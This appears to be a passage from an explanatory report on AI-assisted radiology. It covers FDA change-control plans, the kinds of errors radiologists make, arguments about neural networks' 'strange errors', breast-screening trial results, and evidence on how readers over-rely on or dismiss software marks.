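McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally need a new FDA review when a software change could significantly alter safety or effectiveness, but they can avoid repeated reviews by having FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that each update covered by the plan can then go ahead without a new application. FDA's current advice on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Its *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) created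 a device class for measurement software that comes with such a plan.

A useful plan would limit negative flips as well as average error. Hospitals also need to know which version produced each answer. According to the draft guidance, a new version of a device covered by FDA's identification system needs a new identifier. A hospital that stores this identifier with every score can later tell whether two different answers came from different images or different software versions.

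In October 2025, a manufacturer petitioned FDA to exempt certain radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review before sale, in return for additional controls. In its comments, the American College of Radiology (ACR) argued that accreditation could add safeguards beyond the oversight of manufacturers and devices. In August, FDA (2026) was still asking how it should evaluate generative systems before sale and monitor them afterwards, since their answers can vary even on the same file.

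## Radiologists' errors and the network's errors compared

Radiologists also miss disease, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an error rate of 3% to 5% in their daily work. Doctors know from long experience what kinds of errors to expect from radiologists. A hospital that adds a network needs to know whether the network makes the same kinds of errors and whether the radiologist working with it will catch them.

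### How radiologists err

According to Brady, 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors are failures to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In the rest, the radiologist notices it but misjudges what it means. Brady also reports how Kim and Mansfield sorted 1,269 errors that doctors had discussed at a US Army medical centre over eight years. The main types were:

| Type of error | Share |
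|---|---|
| Missing a visible abnormality (under-reading) | 42% |
| Missing a further abnormality after finding one (satisfaction of search) | 22% |
| Attributing a finding to the wrong cause | 9% |
| Missing an abnormality outside the area of interest | 7% |
| Relying on an earlier report | 6% |
| Not consulting earlier images | 5% |

The largest category only restates that the radiologist missed something, but eye tracking gives more detail. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes experiments in which Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked while they searched chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologists never looked directly at the nodule. In about 25%, they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, and in the other 45%, they looked longer and still made the wrong decision.

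In the best-studied pattern, satisfaction of search, a radiologist who finds one fracture becomes more likely to miss a second. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews three explanations: people stop looking too early, they keep looking for things that resemble the first finding, or the first finding uses up attention and memory. Each has some support, but none explains all the results. Students who search for the letter T among Ls make the same error, so it comes from how people search in general.

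The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees read bone X-rays before and after a day's work, and their accuracy fell by at least 4%. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts had read the mammograms of more than a million women in England and found no such decline within a session. As experts read 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, the share of cancers they found stayed level, and the share of women they recalled for tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Both results could be right, because an hour or two of reading at one's own pace is less tiring than a full day's work.

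Colleagues can anticipate many of these errors because they are prone to them too. They know to keep searching after the first fracture and to check the first and last images of a scan, where many of the abnormalities outside the area of interest were. But knowing these kinds of error would not have let anyone predict most of the individual disagreements in a study that Brady cites. Three experienced radiologists read 60 CT scans again without seeing the original reports. They differed substantially from their own earlier reports in 32% of cases and from other radiologists' reports in 26%.

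### Roger and the hippopotamus

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue that people lack this kind of familiarity with the errors of neural networks. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 judgements and an AI system that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. According to reliabilism, a belief is better justified the more often the process behind it is right, so the AI system's judgement is the better justified one. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that the number of correct judgements is enough to decide which of the two to trust.

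The main illustration comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger sorts photographs into cubes and other things and is nearly always right, but he occasionally labels a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that this would shake our confidence in all of Roger's beliefs about cubes, however good his average. We have to ask what a network's errors look like, which we rarely have to do with ordinary people because we make similar errors ourselves.

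Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it meets two conditions:

1. It results from a change to the input that people do not notice or consider irrelevant to the task.
2. It would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth.

Adversarial images can produce such errors, but so can ordinary images that nobody has tampered with.

In the oncologist example, the patient is either eligible or not, so whenever the oncologist and the AI system disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors never coincide, they disagree on 60 of the 1,000 patients, and the AI system is right in 50 of those cases (83%). Any overlap in their errors raises that percentage. The error counts therefore favour the AI system when nothing else is known about the patient.

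But suppose that 100 of the patients are textbook cases, and that the oncologist is wrong about one of these and the AI system about three. If they disagree about a textbook case, the oncologist is right three times out of four. Rathkopf and Heinrichs are therefore correct that an overall error count is not enough to decide how far to rely on a system for a given patient. Their further conclusion that nobody can accurately quantify how well a network's answer justifies a belief doesn't follow, because a hospital can count the errors on textbook cases separately. Their argument is stronger for erratic errors, because there is no known property of the cases by which the hospital could group those errors.

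They also think it is practically impossible to predict what strange errors will look like, which is probably too strong a claim. In the earlier experiment with everyday photographs, volunteers could usually tell which photographs the networks always got wrong. But many networks shared those errors, and an error that only one network makes may be much harder to predict.

### Whether a yes-or-no answer can be radically wrong

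Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a network can make a radical error if it only reports whether a disease is present. They judge how radical an error is by how far the wrong label is from the correct one. "Elephant" is much closer to "hippopotamus" than "cube" is, but with only two labels every error is the same distance from the truth. Their medical example is therefore a network that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis.

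The displaced hip fracture in Adelaide shows that even a yes-or-no answer can be radically wrong under the definition, which is based on how wrong an error looks to people. That depends on the image as well as the label. The network gave the same wrong answer, "no fracture", for all nine fractures it missed. This would be an ordinary miss for a hairline crack, but it is startling for a bone that has moved well out of line, and arguably stranger than confusing two diseases that can cause similar symptoms.

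Errors look worse in hindsight. Brady cites a study of mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they did. The radiologist who called the Adelaide fracture extremely obvious also knew the diagnosis. The five radiologists in the Adelaide study read that film without knowing it, so their answers would be better evidence of how obvious the fracture was.

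It is also unclear whether the Adelaide miss meets the first condition, because nobody has shown that a trivial change to the film would have corrected the answer. The suggested cause, an unbroken arc along the inner side of the hip, is a sign that radiologists also use, so they are unlikely to consider it irrelevant. The two photographs of one precancerous cervix that a network scored 0.01 and 0.98 clearly meet the first condition, but precancer can be hard to see, so the wrong answer may not look radical.

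### Fewer errors or more familiar ones

Humphreys proposed relying only on models whose answers are never more than a fixed distance from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite set of tests can prove a model stays within the limit, and that the rule would probably exclude some accurate models in favour of less accurate ones with more familiar errors. They concede that excluding the more accurate models is hard to justify where accuracy matters more than avoiding strange errors. For example, an undetected cancer harms a woman just as much if a radiologist might have missed it too.

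The best evidence for this reply is a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other, software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts:

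| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI was more sensitive and found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, a drop that could be due to chance. Many of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years, so the number of women with a missed cancer fell by much less than one might infer from the rise in sensitivity.

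Even if all 82 of those cancers had been odd misses by the software, AI-supported reading would still have done no worse than two radiologists. This is good evidence that odd errors did not outweigh the benefit in this programme, which used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

The trial provides little evidence of how often odd errors occur. A radiologist read every examination, so the results measure the combined performance of radiologists and software. Gommers and colleagues break sensitivity down by age, breast density and whether the cancer was invasive, but these breakdowns would not identify obvious masses to which the software gave low scores.

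Radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of cancers of this kind at the previous screening, according to an estimate that ecancer quotes. That would be 16 to 25 of the 82. Someone would have to review those earlier examinations alongside the software's scores to see whether any showed typical cancers that the software had rated as low risk.

Odd errors may also do harm that a count of missed cancers leaves out. Nina Kottler, a radiology company's chief medical AI officer, told Knowable Magazine that a silly mistake can lead radiologists to dismiss a tool altogether. They would then lose its correct answers too.

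### How often both readers miss the same cancer

Suppose that a radiologist and a network each miss 10% of 1,000 cancers, and that a cancer counts as found if either one finds it. The result depends on how far their misses overlap:

| Overlap | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Independent errors | 10 (1%) |
| Some overlap (an error consistency, or kappa, of 0.22) | 30 (3%) |
| Complete | 100 (10%) |

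If a network misses something that no radiologist would miss, a radiologist can correct the error. A network with odd errors could therefore help radiologists more than one with human-like errors, provided that the radiologist still searches the image properly.

Radiologists and networks make the same errors more often than they would if their errors were independent. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, compared Lunit's program with radiologists' original readings for 454 women who had developed a second cancer in the other breast. Both found 205 of the cancers, the program alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 85.

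Software and radiologists may both miss a cancer because it doesn't show on the mammogram, so this does not prove that they share a weakness. Doctors had found many of these cancers by ultrasound or other means. Among cancers that do show, 205 were found by both and 66 and 38 by only one, so if errors were independent, both would miss about 66 × 38 / 205 = 12. If the other 133 joint misses were invisible on the mammogram, there would be no excess to explain. Nobody has established how many were, but it could be a large share. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed 46 cancers diagnosed between screenings and judged 19 (41%) undetectable on the earlier images even in retrospect.

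The same caution applies to the Norwegian screening data. Koch and colleagues found that Transpara gave less than the top score to 7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 60% of those diagnosed between screenings.

Radiologists catch some of the software's misses when the disease is visible to them. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) covers children with brittle bone disease. In 86 instances, a majority of the study's radiologists (at least five) contradicted the software. They were right in 76 of these, and 52 of those were fractures that the software had missed. However, counting only majority disagreements favours the radiologists, and a hospital usually has one reader per image.

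### What second readers did with the first reader's marks

Sossavi and colleagues tested a human second reader directly. Either a radiologist or the French mammography program read each examination first, and one of four other radiologists then reviewed it with the first reader's marks on display. The table shows the 368 double readings in which there was a cancer:

| | Second reader found it | Second reader missed it |
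|---|---|---|
| First reader found it | 303 | 13 |
| First reader missed it | 20 | 32 |

The 32 joint misses are counted per reading, not per cancer. Each of the four second readers read every examination, so one difficult cancer could account for four of the misses.

The second readers missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, but only 4% of the others. Part of this gap must come from cancers that are hard for either reader to detect, and part may come from the display, since an image without marks can lead the second reader to expect nothing. The 32 cancers that both readers missed include some with a human first reader, so they don't measure how often radiologists fail to correct the software.

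In all 13 dismissals, the second reader rejected the software's correct mark of a cancer. No second reader rejected a radiologist's correct mark. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and the readers had some reason for doubt, because 304 of the 420 areas the software marked (72%) were false alarms. But the dismissals had serious consequences. The pair found 85.2% of cancers when the software read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did.

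Second readers were better at correcting the software's false alarms. Their odds of correcting a first reader's error were about twice as high when the first reader was the software. Telling them who the first reader was raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. A reader can judge a false alarm by examining the marked spot, but has to search the whole image to find a miss.

### When software calls an obvious cancer normal

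Over-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a reader abandons a correct judgement because the software disagrees. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested it with sham software. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. In three of the sessions they saw answers that supposedly came from AI but that a researcher had chosen. Four of the cancers carried the false answer "normal". The radiologists missed these four at the following rates:

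| Session | Missed |
|---|---|
| No AI answer | 2.7% |
| AI answer kept in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| AI answer deleted afterwards | 26.7% |
| AI answer kept, with boxes around suspicious areas | 20.7% |

The first row shows that the cancers were easy for these readers to recognize, so the experiment fairly imitates a network that misses a typical case. A wrong sham answer of "normal" led the readers to dismiss cancers that they would almost always have followed up without it. They did better with a correct sham answer than with none.

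Each row is based on only 20 readings, so the exact rates are uncertain. The benefit of the boxes is also doubtful, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the films for the fourth time. The four mislabelled cancers also had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films left the radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones. They also cite an older mammography study in which readers without software recognised 46% of the cancers that the software had missed, while a separate group using it recognised 21%.

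Both failures fit into the example of 1,000 cancers. With independent errors, 10 cancers are missed by both, 90 are found only by the network and 90 only by the radiologist. Let d be the share of the network's 90 that the radiologist dismisses, and r the share of the radiologist's own 90 that he or she gives up because the network found nothing. The pair then misses

10 + 90d + 90r

The chest experiment implies that r is between about 0.19 and 0.31. If the radiologist never dismissed a correct mark, the pair would miss 27 to 38 cancers, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent and the 100 that the radiologist would miss alone. The pair does worse than the radiologist alone only if d and r add up to more than 1.

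Over-reliance in daily practice is harder to measure. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs, many of them with the help of AI. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative answers and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive answers in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right or stopped checking as carefully, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the data fit either explanation.

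Kottler suggests monitoring how often each radiologist agrees with the software, and talking to anyone who accepts 99 of 100 answers from a tool that is right 95% of the time. This would identify radiologists who accept nearly everything, but one who accepts 95 of the 100 answers could still have accepted all five wrong ones and rejected five correct ones. Detecting that requires comparing the radiologist's decisions with confirmed diagnoses.
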